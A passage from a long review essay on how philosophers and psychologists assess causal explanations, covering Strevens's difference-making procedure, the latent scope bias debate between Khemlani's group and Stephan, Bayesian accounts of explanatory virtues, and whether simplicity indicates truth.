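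Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, starts from a similar picture but accepts partial answers more readily. Every event has a long and complicated causal history, and to explain the event is to give some information about that history, though not necessarily all of it. Hitchcock and Woodward quote Lewis as writing that "explanation is something we may have more or less of". For example, the peanut oil in Smith's drink and his nut allergy both belong to the causal history of his death, so someone who mentions either has explained the death to some extent.

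Lewis also distinguished plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Smith's death has the same causal history whichever question is asked, but a contrast can make the choice of which cause to cite much less capricious than Mill suggested. Suppose another guest drank from the same glass and was fine. The allergy explains why Smith died and the other guest did not, since both of them swallowed the oil. The oil explains why Smith died at this party and not at last week's, since he had the allergy both times.

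However, the questioner has to choose the contrast, and two cases often differ in more than one respect. People also do not always cite only the differences. In the example of the match and the room without oxygen, they preferred to cite the striking too.

Experiments on manipulation suggest that people favour some causes even when several were needed. Blanchard and colleagues cite Phillips and Shaw (2015) and Murray and Lombrozo (2016), who studied bad outcomes that one person brought about under another's control. For example, a guard might leave a gate open because a hypnotist planned it. Blanchard and colleagues report that people were less inclined to see someone in the guard's position as the cause if a third party had intentionally controlled them. They suggest that people were responding to the stability of the causal relation. The relation between the guard and the open gate is unstable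 because it holds only while the hypnotist wants the gate open.

If that is right, people choose causes for a reason that Mill overlooked. But they may also have been excusing the guard. "He didn't cause it" can mean "he wasn't to blame", and people would give the same answer here whether they were judging stability or blame. A better test would use a machine that somebody else controls, since few people would feel a need to excuse a machine.

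### Removing what makes no difference

In his book *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for deciding what belongs in an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one begins with a detailed physical description of everything that influenced an event, from which it follows that the event occurred. One then drops or blurs every detail not needed for this to follow. Whatever is left made a difference to the event and forms the explanation.

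Suppose that a child throws a ball through a kitchen window. With some invented figures, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Decide exactly what to explain. Here it is the fact that the window broke, not how or when it broke.
2. Describe the influences. A hard red ball weighing 0.16 kg hit the pane at 20 metres per second while a radio was playing. The energy of the ball was ½ × 0.16 × 20², or 32 joules. The pane breaks whenever a hard object hits it with more than 10 joules.
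3. Try leaving out each item. Without the radio or the ball's colour, it still follows that the window broke, so both can go. Without the impact it does not follow, so the impact stays. The strength of the pane stays too, because a tougher one might have survived.
4. Make the remaining items less exact. The ball's precise weight and speed are unnecessary, because the break still follows if a hard object hit the pane with more than 10 joules.
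5. Stop before combining causes of very different kinds. "Either a hard object hit the pane or a sonic boom shook it" is less specific still, and the break would follow from it if the boom was strong enough. Strevens rules it out because he requires the causes that an explanation covers to be physically similar, a condition he calls cohesion.

The window broke because a hard object hit it with enough energy to break a pane of that strength. If the householder wants to know why some of the glass landed three metres inside the room, the explanation may have to include the ball's speed again.

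The procedure does not fix the number of causes in advance. Smith's death does not follow from the peanut oil or the allergy alone, so the explanation keeps both. If two balls had hit the window together, each with 32 joules, the procedure would allow either ball to be left out but not both, so the explanation would cite one ball. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants, by contrast, preferred to cite both causes in cases like this.

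Cohesion is the most disputed part of the account, because Strevens uses fundamental physics to determine which causes are similar, and few people who explain everyday events know the relevant physics. Ecologists use the same pair of equations, called Lotka-Volterra, for many different predators and their prey. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically, so by Strevens's standard an explanation that relies only on the equations is not very deep. He allows ecologists to treat the physical details as a black box, but thinks that including them would improve the explanation. The encyclopedia reports Angela Potochnik's objection that the scientists who use the equations seem content with them as they are.

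### Better, or only cheaper to state?

Almost anyone would give the short explanation of the broken window. Philosophers disagree about whether it is better than a complete physical description or only easier to give.

In a 1999 paper that the encyclopedia discusses, Elliott Sober argued that one can always add lower-level detail without making an explanation worse. In his view, the strongest objection to the added detail is that it "explains too much". If some people find the shorter version more illuminating, he thought, that is a fact about them rather than the explanation. Lewis's view is also consistent with this position, since a longer account gives more information about the causal history.

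Kitcher and Strevens, by contrast, think that irrelevant detail can obscure what mattered. One of Sober's own examples gives them some support. Tobacco smoke contains several substances that cause lung cancer. Each makes a difference to only some cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to most, and doctors who want to prevent lung cancer tell people to stop smoking. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, goes further and argues that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. One of his reasons is that a higher-level law could apply even to systems that the laws of physics rule out. Hitchcock and Woodward would reject this reason because it concerns only how many systems the law covers.

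Their own theory also has a problem here. Critics say that if deeper explanations answer more questions about what would have happened, a description of every molecule should always be deepest. Woodward has since argued that less detailed facts can make more detailed ones irrelevant. Given the temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, facts about its individual molecules may make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour.

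The dispute is about whether "this detail made no difference" is information that the complete description lacks. A record of a ball hitting a window at 20 metres per second does not include the fact that 15 would also have broken it. A householder choosing new glass needs to know about the 10 joules, which the short explanation provides. The abstract explanation therefore adds something to a bare record of what happened. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) supports this view, arguing that abstract explanations have much in common with causal explanations that show what an outcome depends on.

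For human purposes the abstract explanation is often better, because nobody can calculate the 10 joules from a complete physical description of a window, let alone do the equivalent for lung cancer. Sober's side can reply that someone with the complete description and all the laws of physics could do it. That may be true, and such a person might have no use for the abstract explanation.

This defence covers only abstraction that removes details that made no difference. "High cholesterol" is more abstract than "high low-density cholesterol" but explains John's heart disease less well, because it leaves out the type of cholesterol, which is the detail that matters.

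## Whether people prefer explanations that cover more

Philosophers may value generality for reasons that don't matter to someone who only wants to know why a window broke. Psychologists have therefore tested whether ordinary people value it too, and found that it depends on the kind of generality. People favour explanations that account for more of the known facts, and they favour causal relations that hold in more circumstances. But they prefer concrete explanations to abstract ones. Psychologists disagree about whether people object to explanations that predict effects nobody has checked.

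### Accounting for more of the known facts

Read and Marcus-Newhall found that people preferred the explanation that covered all of Cheryl's symptoms. Lombrozo points out that this kind of preference is hard to distinguish from ordinary reasoning about probability. Suppose that Chris is tired and has lost weight, that chronic fatigue syndrome always causes both symptoms, and that insomnia always causes tiredness. Suppose also that one in 20 people with insomnia loses weight for some unrelated reason. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20 to 1 in favour of chronic fatigue syndrome. A doctor who cares only about probability will also choose the syndrome, unless it is at least 20 times rarer than insomnia.

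People also prefer a diagnosis that explains varied symptoms to one that explains the same number of closely related symptoms. This can be sensible because a cough and a sore throat often occur together whatever the cause, but a cough and a rash seldom do. A cough and a rash are therefore stronger evidence for a disease that would produce both.

One study that Lombrozo reviews is harder to explain by probability. Participants learned that the disease was definitely present, but they still judged a disease that explained three observed symptoms to be a better explanation than one that explained a single symptom.

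Preston and Epley (2005), in *Explanations Versus Applications*, studied how much people value a belief (how meaningful, relevant and important it seems) rather than how good an explanation it provides. In three experiments, people valued scientific and religious beliefs more after using them to explain other observations, and less after explaining why the beliefs themselves exist. According to Lombrozo, using a belief to explain more did not have a comparable effect on how probable people thought it was.

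The drop in value seems to conflict with Read and Marcus-Newhall's finding that people favour explanations that are themselves explained. One possible reason for the difference is that explaining a belief can cast doubt on it. If someone's upbringing fully explains why they believe in God, the belief may seem to depend less on whether it is true. Explaining why Cheryl became pregnant gives no similar reason to doubt that she is pregnant.

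### Searching for a rule without exceptions

If people value breadth, asking them to explain something should make them look for patterns that cover every case. Williams and Lombrozo tested this in 2010 with drawings of eight invented figures, four labelled "glorps" and four labelled "drents". Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, an easily noticed pattern that correctly sorted only six of the eight. A less obvious pattern sorted all eight, because every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat ones.

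Some participants explained why each figure might belong to its category, without being told whether they were right. Others described the figures, thought aloud or studied them however they liked. Across three experiments, participants who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet than the others, who tended to notice only the rule about bodies.

Lombrozo concludes from a later experiment that explaining makes people keep looking for a broad pattern even when there isn't one. Half of the participants were given figures that no general rule could sort, so they could sort them perfectly only by memorising the peculiarities of each one. When a rule covered every figure, people who explained learned faster and made fewer errors than those who did not, but when no such rule existed, they learned more slowly and made more errors. If explaining simply made people pay more attention,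 it should have helped in both cases.

These experiments measured what people looked for rather than how they rated finished explanations. A rule that covers every figure is also the most accurate one, so people might look for it just to sort the figures correctly. But when there was no such rule, people who wanted only accuracy should have given up looking and memorised the figures. The explainers' extra errors suggest they were slow to switch to memorising.

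### Causal relations that hold in more circumstances

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested whether people care about the stability of a causal relationship. In their example, mutations in one gene raise the risk of breast cancer equally in rich and poor people. Mutations in another gene raise the risk of alcoholism just as strongly on average, but have almost no effect in rich people. The researchers wanted to know whether people would be equally willing to say that each mutation "causes" its disease.

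To keep average strength separate from stability, they used a standard measure of causal strength:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

For example, if an illness affects 70% of the animals that eat a certain plant and 30% of those that don't, ΔP is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In the first experiment, 182 people read about invented animals, plants and minerals. In one story, lizard-like creatures called zelmos were more likely to develop sore antennas if they ate yona plants. Participants then saw separate results for zelmos that drank salty water and those that drank fresh water.

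| Version | ΔP in one group | ΔP in the other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Unstable | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

In the unstable version, the plants were a slightly stronger cause on average, but participants were much less willing to agree that eating them causes sore antennas. The result was similar for statements about zelmos in general and about a single zelmo called Timmy. It also made no difference whether the statement used "caused" or "because of".

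The unstable relation also covered fewer animals, since it held for only half of the zelmos. People might have been objecting to that, so the second experiment, with 393 participants, set the proportion of zelmos living in the circumstances where the relation held at 30%, 50% or 70%. People again gave lower ratings to unstable relations, and the proportion made no reliable difference. They seem to have cared more about whether the relation failed in some circumstance than about how many animals it covered. But each participant saw only one proportion, and people might pay more attention to it if they could compare 30% with 70%.

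Participants may also have disliked the statements for leaving something out. Someone who knows that the plants are harmful only with salty water misleads people by saying just that they cause soreness. In the third experiment, Vasilyeva and colleagues therefore asked 201 people about their own intentions and about a causal claim. Participants read about an imaginary trial in which a year of folate supplements doubled average bone density compared with a placebo. In the stable version, density doubled in people with either of two equally common gene variants. In the unstable version, folate helped only people with one of them, variant A.

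People who read the unstable version were less inclined to agree that folate increases bone density, and less likely to consider taking it themselves. The differences were moderate, at 0.51 and 0.42 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in how many wanted a free brochure or would give an hour to join a clinical trial.

The researchers argue that folate had the same expected utility in both versions, because participants didn't know which variant they had. This holds only if each gain in bone density is worth as much as the last. If the average doubles but people with variant B gain nothing, density must triple in people with variant A, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Participants were therefore comparing folate that would double their density with folate that had an even chance of tripling it or doing nothing. Someone who mainly wants to avoid fragile bones has a good reason to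 prefer the first, even without a general preference for stable causes.

The experiments also tested only statements that left out the condition the relation depended on, so they do not show that people prefer a relation that holds everywhere to a narrower one whose limits are clearly stated. "Folate increases bone density in people with variant A" has what Blanchard and colleagues call guidance, and people might like it as much as a stable claim without conditions.

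### Concrete and abstract explanations

An explanation can also cover more cases by leaving out details, as Strevens recommends. For example, "a hard object hit the window with more than 10 joules of energy" would explain many more broken windows than "a red ball hit the window at 20 metres per second".

Bechlivanidis and colleagues reported in 2017 that their participants preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones, and often did not rate an explanation lower for including irrelevant details.

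If people reason correctly, this preference cannot come from thinking that the concrete explanation is more probable, because a red ball hitting the window is only one of the ways a hard object could hit it. People may like the extra detail because it helps them picture what happened, as Ahn and colleagues suggested about Kim's accident. If they know how windows break, they can also often work out the abstract explanation from the concrete one, but they can't work out from the abstract explanation that a ball was involved.

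The preference may also depend on what people want the explanation for. Stephan cites a suggestion by Sloman, Zemla and colleagues that a policymaker might favour an abstract explanation that applies to many cases, while a private investigator might want every detail of a single case. Someone investigating one broken window is more like the private investigator than the policymaker.

### The latent scope bias

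So far, the facts that an explanation covers have been known. The dispute over latent scope concerns explanations that also predict facts nobody has checked. Take the man with a spear from the invented tribe, who is either a hunter or a fisherman with an unseen net. Bayes' rule gives:

P(hunter | spear) / P(fisherman | spear) = (0.5 / 0.5) × (1 / 1) = 1

The man is equally likely to be a hunter or a fisherman. All 100 members of the tribe carry spears and 50 are hunters, so seeing his spear doesn't help you tell which he is. Choosing "fisherman" implies that he has a net you haven't seen, but that doesn't make it less probable, because choosing "hunter" equally implies that he has no net.

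Khemlani and colleagues first reported the bias in 2010, using problems that were mostly about spells from Harry Potter. In a typical problem, one spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has the other symptoms. Thirty people wrote the most satisfying explanation in their own words. They named the spell with the smaller latent scope (fewer symptoms not known to be present or absent) in 72% of their answers, the other spell in 7%, and neither in 21%. When a known symptom could come from only one of the spells, they nearly always chose that spell.

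Later experiments in the series dealt with possible misunderstandings:

- One group learned that a magical examination had revealed only some of the symptoms. They still rated the narrower spell more likely, at 0.76 against 0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3.
- Another group learned that the two spells were equally common and always caused their symptoms. When they had to choose, they picked the narrower spell 80% of the time.
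- A third group judged diseases whose effects show up only in blood tests, some of which had not come back from the laboratory. They rated the narrower disease more likely, at 0.85 against 0.40, and the diseases' base rates had no reliable effect on their ratings.

These groups were small, with 31, 26 and 25 people. The last experiment had 37 people and used odd events and explanations that other participants had thought of. In one event, George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. A mid-life crisis could account for many other things he might do, whereas disliking the new colour could account for very few. People chose the narrower explanation 64% of the time. Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower explanations may also have made these events more probable. Most people in a mid-life crisis don't shave their heads, but someone who hates his new hair colour has an obvious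 reason to.

The researchers proposed that people prefer the explanation that predicts the most observed effects and the fewest unobserved ones. They argued that people do not simply assume unobserved effects are absent. When they asked 30 other people how likely it was that a patient like Daryl had the extra symptom, the average answer was 0.03 on the same scale, almost exactly at the midpoint.

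### Guessing the missing evidence

Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil offered a different account in 2016, which they called inferred evidence. As Stephan describes it, people guess what the missing evidence would show and then treat the guess as an observation. The guess depends on how common the effect is. For example, few people have abnormal valine levels, so a doctor assumes the patient's valine is normal and rules out the disease that would have raised it.

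One of Stephan's later scenarios shows where this goes wrong. Two gene mutations are equally common. Both cause abnormal levels of a blood substance called gludon, and one also causes abnormal levels of another, called lian. In a study of 200 people, 10 had abnormal lian. If only that mutation affects lian and nobody has both mutations, about 10 of the 200 have each one:

| | Abnormal gludon | Abnormal lian |
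|---|---|---|
| 10 people with the first mutation | 10 | 0 |
| 10 people with the second mutation | 10 | 10 |
| 180 people with neither | 0 | 0 |

Only 5% of the whole group have abnormal lian. But a patient with abnormal gludon must be one of the 20 people with a mutation, and half of those 20 have abnormal lian. Someone who applies the 5% to this patient concludes that the first mutation is 19 times as probable as the second, when the two are equally probable.

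Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues summarise the experiments behind this account in a 2024 review. In several of these, people favoured the narrower explanation only when the unchecked effect was rare. When people ranked base rates by relevance, they put the unchecked effect's base rate first, although it made no difference to the answer.

The account does not easily explain some other results. Four- and five-year-old children preferred the narrower explanation of a machine that could turn on a light and a fan, even though they had learned that each effect happened half the time. Stephan also doubts that people who read about the tribe think about how few people in the world carry nets. They rarely mentioned this when he asked them to explain their answers.

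### Stephan's objections

Stephan thinks that many people who answer "hunter" have a good reason. If you are close enough to see the man's spear, you would probably see a net too. Suppose you would miss the net on one fisherman in five. Out of 50 hunters and 50 fishermen, the men who seemed to have no net would be all 50 hunters and 10 of the fishermen, so the odds would be 5 to 1 in favour of "hunter". People who reason this way are using a fact about the situation that the experimenter did not intend to give them, not ignoring the laws of probability.

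Stephan tested this in six experiments with 2,200 participants in all. He wrote a second version of the problem in which everyone in the tribe wears a colourful headdress and the fishermen also have a golden molar, which is easy to miss. If you would miss it on 19 fishermen in 20, the odds against someone being a fisherman when you see no golden molar are 50 to 47.5, so not seeing one is almost no evidence that he isn't a fisherman.

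When people could answer "both equally likely", none of the 50 who read about headdresses and molars leaned towards "hunter", compared with 24% in the original version. In another experiment, with stories about plants, stamps and watches, people again showed a small average bias only when the missing feature should have been easy to see.

When people had to choose one option, however, 93% chose "hunter" in the version with the molar, compared with 80% in the version with the net. This is not what Stephan had predicted. He suggests that people who have to choose look for any reason they can find. Several wrote, for example, that they would be more likely to meet a hunter on land because fishermen spend time on the water.

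Stephan also tested the wording of the question. In the largest experiment, 720 people read about life-shortening mutations that affect gludon and lian. When asked which mutation was the "most probable" explanation, 11% leaned towards the one with fewer effects, compared with 22% when asked which was the "most satisfying" and 28% when asked which "would be" the most satisfying. Some explained that it would be better for the patient to have only one problem. In an earlier experiment, people who read that the mutations lengthened life tended to lean towards the one with more effects.

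The last experiment removed as many of these influences as possible. Its 560 participants saw a picture of a duck on a lake. One mutation turns a duck's beak and feet blue, and another turns only the beak blue. The duck had a blue beak and its feet were under water. (Some saw a duck with blue feet and its head under water instead.) Only 6% leaned towards the narrower mutation. When Stephan told participants that just 5% of the ducks had the hidden feature, the share rose to 12%, as the theory of inferred evidence predicts.

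### The reply

In their reply, Khemlani and colleagues listed 44 studies: 35 earlier ones, seven by Stephan and two new ones of their own. In most of them, people preferred the narrower explanation, across many kinds of question and subject matter. In the new studies, 187 people wrote their own explanations of patients' symptoms. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. Stephan's figures are percentages of people, and the others are percentages of answers.

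| Study | Problem | How people answered | Chose or leaned towards the narrower explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemlani and colleagues, 2010 | Spells | Own words | 72% |
| Khemlani and colleagues, 2010 | Equally common spells | Forced choice | 80% |
| Stephan, 2023 | Spear and net | Forced choice | 80% |
| Stephan, 2023 | Spear and net | Scale | 24% |
| Stephan, 2023 | Headdress and molar | Scale | 0% |
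| Stephan, 2023 | Ducks, frequency not given | Scale | 6% |
| Stephan, 2023 | Ducks, frequency given | Scale | 12% |
| Khemlani and colleagues, 2024 | Diseases, "most satisfying" | Own words | 55% |
| Khemlani and colleagues, 2024 | Diseases, "most likely" | Own words | 62% |

The new results count against the view that only a forced choice produces a large bias. They also count against the idea that people merely want the best outcome for the patient, because the bias was no stronger when the question used the word "satisfying".

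But participants in the new studies weren't told why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so they could have assumed, as Stephan suggests, that a doctor would have noticed those symptoms if they were present. Asking for "the most likely explanation" also implies that one explanation is more likely than the others. Stephan's scale may instead push people toward the correct answer, because its midpoint states that answer, and people who are just unsure may choose it too.

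When people wrote freely, about a third of the answers were noncommittal in both sides' experiments. Perhaps a third of people notice without help that they can't tell, and many more agree when given that answer as an option.

The list of 44 studies is less decisive than its length suggests. It records whether each study found a preference but not how large the preference was, and some of the preferences appeared only when the unchecked effect was rare. Nearly all of the 35 earlier studies came from teams that included at least one of the reply's four authors. An exception is a 2022 study by Tsukamura and colleagues, who found the bias only in a subgroup of participants, as Stephan did.

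Some earlier studies answer several of Stephan's objections at once. In experiments about products, participants responded on a scale, the effects were mostly neutral, and the researchers gave various reasons for the missing evidence. Participants still favoured the cause with fewer unchecked effects.

The reason given for a missing test result matters because some reasons can themselves be clues. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues told people that a blood test was not back from the laboratory, and the bias towards the narrower explanation was as large as when they gave no reason. Stephan replied that people might wonder why only one test was late. In a supplementary experiment, he instead told participants that they had spilled coffee on the results, and 12% favoured the narrower explanation, compared with 29% when he gave no reason.

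### What remains in dispute

Each side accepts much of the other's evidence. Stephan agrees that some people make a real mistake. In the experiment with ducks, 12 of the 280 people who knew how rare the hidden feature was gave that as their reason. He also accepts that people try to infer missing evidence, though he thinks they usually do so sensibly. He allows that the bias may be stronger in children, and notes that two participants described a first impulse towards the narrower explanation, which they might have followed under time pressure.

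Khemlani and colleagues accept that "satisfying" is ambiguous, that people differ widely and that earlier studies also found small average biases. They reply that a small bias can still matter if many people share it and have to choose.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "robust". Stephan means a bias that most people show and that changes little with the details of the task. Khemlani and colleagues mean one that keeps appearing on average across different tasks. The duck experiment therefore supports both conclusions. There was a measurable bias among people who knew that the hidden feature was rare, but 88% of them did not lean towards the narrower explanation.

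None of the 44 studies combined answers in people's own words with a clear, accidental reason for the missing evidence. A study that did could settle much of what remains uncertain. Participants would see a photograph of a man from the tribe holding a spear, but the part of the photograph that would show whether he also had a net would have been torn off by accident. Some participants would write down what they thought he was, and others would say how many of 100 such men would be hunters. The researchers would tell one group that people in neighbouring tribes almost never carry nets, tell another that they nearly always do, and tell a third nothing about the neighbours.

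If Stephan is right, very few people in the third group should favour "hunter", even when they answer in their own words. If people guess whether the person has a net from how common nets are, they should favour "hunter" when the neighbours rarely carry nets and "fisherman" when they usually do. If people simply dislike unchecked predictions, as the 2010 paper proposed, they should favour "hunter" in all three groups. The study would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 6% and 12% in the experiment with ducks.

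## Whether simple and general explanations are more likely to be true

Calling the man with the spear a hunter is a mistake only if the question was which answer is more probable. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the "likeliest" explanation, the one most likely to be true, from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The two can differ. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep is almost certainly true but gives hardly any understanding. A conspiracy theory might make sense of many strange facts and still be very improbable.

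Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and some scientists have said they do. *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children* (Johnston, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) quotes the physicist Hermann Bondi, who once put a suggestion to Einstein that seemed reasonable. Einstein did not dispute it, but he called it ugly and lost interest. It is hard to show experimentally whether people rely on this kind of instinct or work out probabilities, because an explanation with one cause is usually both lovelier and likelier, as Johnston and colleagues point out.

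Researchers have suggested four reasons for these preferences. People may be estimating probabilities, overlooking causes that are absent, looking for explanations they can use later, or favoring efficient methods in general.

### Explanatory virtues inside Bayes' rule

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the explanatory virtues are parts of a single calculation of probability. They take the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns multiplication into addition, so that each part adds to or subtracts from a total score. For an explanation A and two facts, E1 and E2, the score is:

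log P(A | E1 and E2) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + log P(A) + constant

descriptiveness = log P(E1 | A) + log P(E2 | A)

co-explanation = log { P(E1 and E2 | A) / [P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A)] }

Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact by itself. Co-explanation measures how much better the explanation predicts the facts together than one would expect from its separate predictions. The prior probability, P(A), covers whatever counts for or against the explanation before anyone looks at the facts, including its simplicity. The constant is the same for every explanation, so it does not affect comparisons.

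Suppose two students hand in essays with the same strange mistake, which appears in one essay in 100. They may have copied from the same web page or worked separately. If one such page in 100 contains the mistake, and copying always reproduces it, each essay has a 1 in 100 chance of containing it under either explanation, so the two explanations are equal in descriptiveness. But the chance that both essays contain it is 1 in 100 if the students copied and 1 in 10,000 if they worked separately, so co-explanation favours copying by 100 to 1.

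Even then, copying may not be the more likely explanation. If only one pair of students in 1,000 copies from the same page, the prior odds of copying are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are about 1 to 10. A second shared mistake, equally rare and unrelated to the first, would raise the odds to about 10 to 1.

In Lombrozo's experiments, every disease always produced its symptoms, so descriptiveness and co-explanation are both 0. This means only the prior probability could favour the single disease.

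Generality can affect how probable people judge an explanation to be, either before or after they observe the facts. An explanation that has accounted for many observed facts gets credit through its likelihood, which is how probable those facts would be if the explanation were true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish this from how definite an explanation's predictions are and how strongly it connects different facts, both of which people can judge before observing anything. They think either feature can count for or against an explanation. For example, definite predictions are easier to test, but the world may not be that predictable.

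A general claim cannot be more probable than a narrower claim it implies. For example, "this drug lowers everyone's fever" implies "this drug lowers children's fever". Good results in adults would make the first claim more probable, but never more probable than the second.

On this account, people reason badly when they give one part of the score too much weight. Conspiracy theories tend to score well on descriptiveness and co-explanation, because they account for facts that the official story leaves out and connect events that seem unrelated. They score worse on simplicity, because each piece of contrary evidence requires another plotter or cover-up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that believers overvalue the connections, but also note that some conspiracies are real, so a fixed rule against such theories would sometimes fail.

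The formula is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test whether people weigh its parts correctly, but the formula does not specify how much simplicity should add to the prior. Someone who preferred complicated explanations could equally assign those a higher prior. Whether simplicity is a sign of truth therefore depends on facts about the subject matter.

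### When parsimony is evidence

Elliott Sober has argued over several decades, most fully in *Ockham's Razors* (2015), that an explanation's simplicity is evidence for its truth only when some feature of the particular case makes it so. He thinks that anyone who appeals to simplicity should be able to say what that feature is.

One of his points holds whatever the facts of the case. A doctor who says that Chris has insomnia, without mentioning poor appetite, is at least as likely to be right as one who says that Chris has both. But a doctor who says that Chris has insomnia and does *not* have a poor appetite is making a further claim, which needs its own evidence. It is therefore safe to apply Ockham's razor by leaving unneeded causes unmentioned, but much riskier to apply it by denying them.

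Parsimony can also affect the likelihood. Biologists often explain a trait that two species share by a single common ancestor instead of two separate origins. As with the essays, the single origin is better supported only if separate origins would make the match less probable. If 90% of essays and 90% of web pages contained the mistake, two students who copied would both have it 90% of the time, and two who worked separately would both have it 81% of the time, so the evidence would favour copying by only 1.1 to 1. If only one of the two essays contained the mistake, the evidence would count against copying.

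Sober's remaining reason is that a formula with fewer adjustable numbers may predict new data better than one with many, even if neither is true. The formula with many can fit accidental features of past data and then do badly on new data.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain how far mathematics supports that argument. They imagine a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants a rule for predicting from colour and softness whether the next one will be good. If the shopper considers only rules that draw a straight line between good and bad mangoes, a theorem shows that, with enough tasted mangoes, the chosen rule's error rate on those mangoes will probably be close to its error rate on new ones. This guarantee weakens as the set of permitted rules becomes more flexible, and it disappears if the shopper allows curves of unlimited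 complexity. But a set that is too simple may not contain any good rule.

The theorem is about the whole set of rules the shopper was willing to consider, so it gives no reason to think a particular rule is true because it is simple. This matters in machine learning because large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, even though the sets of rules they can learn are far too flexible for the theorem to explain why. Some researchers explain this success by saying that training favours the simplest of the rules that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single rule with good prediction, and that calling a property "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption sound like an established principle.

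Chris's doctor is choosing between individual diagnoses, so the theorem cannot justify favouring "one disease" over "two diseases" either. To favour one disease, the doctor has to rely on how common the diseases are and how often they produce the symptoms.

### Whether people use simplicity to estimate probability

People who don't know how common the diseases are have to guess. In the 2022 experiments by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, people who knew only which diseases caused which symptoms estimated that 33% of aliens had the single disease and 23% had the pair. As they also gave the single disease a higher likelihood (81% against 66%), Bayes' rule turns their average estimates into posterior odds of about 1.8 to 1:

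(33.2 × 80.5) / (22.6 × 66.1) = 1.8

So people had some reason, by their own estimates, to favour the single disease, but they favoured it more than those estimates could account for. This extra preference shrank for judgements of probability when the researchers supplied the numbers. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people also use simplicity as a direct clue to the posterior probability, which spares them from combining a prior with a likelihood. The analysis added the effects of the two estimates, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them, but the extra preference hardly changed when the researchers allowed for this in the first study.

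Prior probability affected ratings of how satisfying an explanation was much less than ratings of how probable it was. In the second study, each additional percentage point of prior probability raised ratings of probability by 0.54 points but ratings of satisfaction by only 0.18. In the first study, people's estimates of the prior had no detectable effect on satisfaction.

*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* gives some evidence that using simplicity can make people more accurate, which none of the above establishes. People who relied on simplicity made slower but more accurate judgements, and they generally combined it with the probabilities. This result could easily change with different problems, since simplicity will help most where the explanation with one cause is usually right.

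Other results challenge the idea that simplicity affects people's judgments through prior probability. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that mathematical errors biased people's estimates of prior probability towards the complex explanation. The estimates from 2022 may contain the same bias. If the three diseases were independent and each affected 33% of aliens, only 11% would have any given pair, about half of what people guessed. People can think that one disease is more common than two and still underestimate the difference.

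*Re-Evaluating* also reports that people sometimes favoured the simple explanation when they judged posterior probability, but not when the complex explanation was worded more clearly or when they had seen several similar problems. These changes did not affect the number of causes, so people may have been responding to how easy an explanation was to think about, which usually, but not always, goes with having fewer causes.

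In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a set of experiments with 1,312 people, labelling an explanation "simplest" biased people's choices beyond what the base rates or the rules of probability justified. Labels such as "most complex" and "most unifying" had no consistent effect. People resisted the "simplest" label better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. A label does not change how common a cause is, so people who follow it are not judging by probability, although they may assume that whoever wrote it knows something they don't.

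### Causes that people leave out

The second answer is that people try to judge probability but leave out part of the calculation. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use two terms from Sober to describe the omitted part. An "agnostic" explanation cites the causes that are present and leaves open whether any others are present. An "atheist" explanation also rules out the other causes.

Suppose a repair shop services old coffee machines. A worn pump always makes a machine slow and noisy. A clogged filter always makes it slow, and a loose casing always makes it noisy. Nothing else causes either problem. The faults occur independently, and 20% of the machines have a worn pump, 40% have a clogged filter and 40% have a loose casing. A customer brings in a machine that is both slow and noisy.

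If the mechanic ignores absent faults, the pump is the more probable explanation:

worn pump: 0.20

clogged filter and loose casing: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

If the mechanic counts them, the order reverses:

worn pump, good filter, firm casing: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072

clogged filter, loose casing, good pump: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128

The table shows why both calculations are correct. Of every 1,000 machines, 328 are slow and noisy.

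| Faults in the slow and noisy machines | Number |
|---|---|
| Pump only | 72 |
| Pump and filter | 48 |
| Pump and casing | 48 |
| All three | 32 |
| Filter and casing only | 128 |

Of these 328 machines, 200 have a worn pump and 160 have both a faulty filter and a faulty casing. Replacing only the pump would fix 72 machines, while repairing only the filter and casing would fix 128. A mechanic can therefore use the agnostic calculation to judge whether the pump is worn, but not whether it is the only part to replace.

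Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave people explanations that denied the other causes, so the correct calculation was the atheist one, which includes the probability that those causes were absent. Each cause was present in 20% of cases in one condition and 80% in the other. The correct odds are 4 to 1 in favour of one cause in the 20% condition and 4 to 1 in favour of two causes in the 80% condition. Someone who ignores the absent causes should favour one cause in both conditions, by 5 to 1 in the first and 5 to 4 in the second.

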